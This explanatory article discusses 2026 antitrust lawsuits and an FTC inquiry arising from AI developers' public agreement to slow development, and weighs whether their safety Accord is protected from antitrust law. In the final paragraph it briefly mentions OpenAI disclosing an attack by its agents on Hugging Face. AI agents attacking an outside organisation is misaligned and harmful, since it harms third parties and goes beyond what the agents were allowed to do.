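Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (xAI's new name) and Google on 18 September 2026, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which made subscriptions less valuable. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the case centres on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on slowing down and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers mentioned the pressure against slowing down unilaterally.

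The plaintiffs will have to show more than that four executives held similar opinions. If each company decided for itself how fast to go, there was no illegal agreement, even if all of them had read the same essay. Emails or meetings between the companies about release dates would be much stronger evidence. The July statement called on the government to support a global slowdown, and the Supreme Court has long protected rivals who jointly petition the government. The plaintiffs do not object to a company that slows down by itself or, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies that ask for regulation.

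Proving a loss may be just as hard, since a court would have to estimate how much better the models would otherwise have been and what the difference was worth to a subscriber. In a September poll reported by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. That opinion would not be a defence, because antitrust law protects competition even when the public wants less of it.

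The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and to move to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed both in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

That month four nonprofits made almost the opposite demand. They sued the same companies and Meta under California's unfair competition law, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Developers could satisfy both lawsuits, because a company that slows down by its own decision or under a court order has made no agreement with its rivals. But it may lose customers to them, which is why Amodei wanted coordination.

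### Do the Accord's meetings have protection?

The president's signature does not exempt the Accord from antitrust law. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity. The Justice Department could tell the Accord's signatories that it has no plans to sue them, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

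Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government in his essay to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hawley also opposed an exemption.

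The Defense Production Act offers one possible route. It lets the president arrange voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must follow set procedures, and the attorney general must find that no less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. The Accord's published text does not seem to invoke this law.

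The signatories face the least antitrust risk if they discuss how to test and audit models and leave each company to decide when to release its own. The Accord mostly covers testing and auditing. It does not address slowing down, which disappointed some critics but makes the signatories' meetings easier to defend in court. Keeping minutes, having a lawyer present and publishing standards that smaller developers can also use would reduce the risk further. A narrow antitrust exemption for warnings about dangerous models would be reasonable, but one that covered release dates would let the largest developers decide together how much competition to allow.

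The FTC enforces both antitrust and consumer protection law. On 30 September an official confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so September's talk of slowing down cannot have prompted it. An investigation into safety need not lead to an antitrust case. But it could give the FTC, as an outside body, company records that the Accord keeps internal, and the FTC can go to court if it finds that a developer has broken the law.
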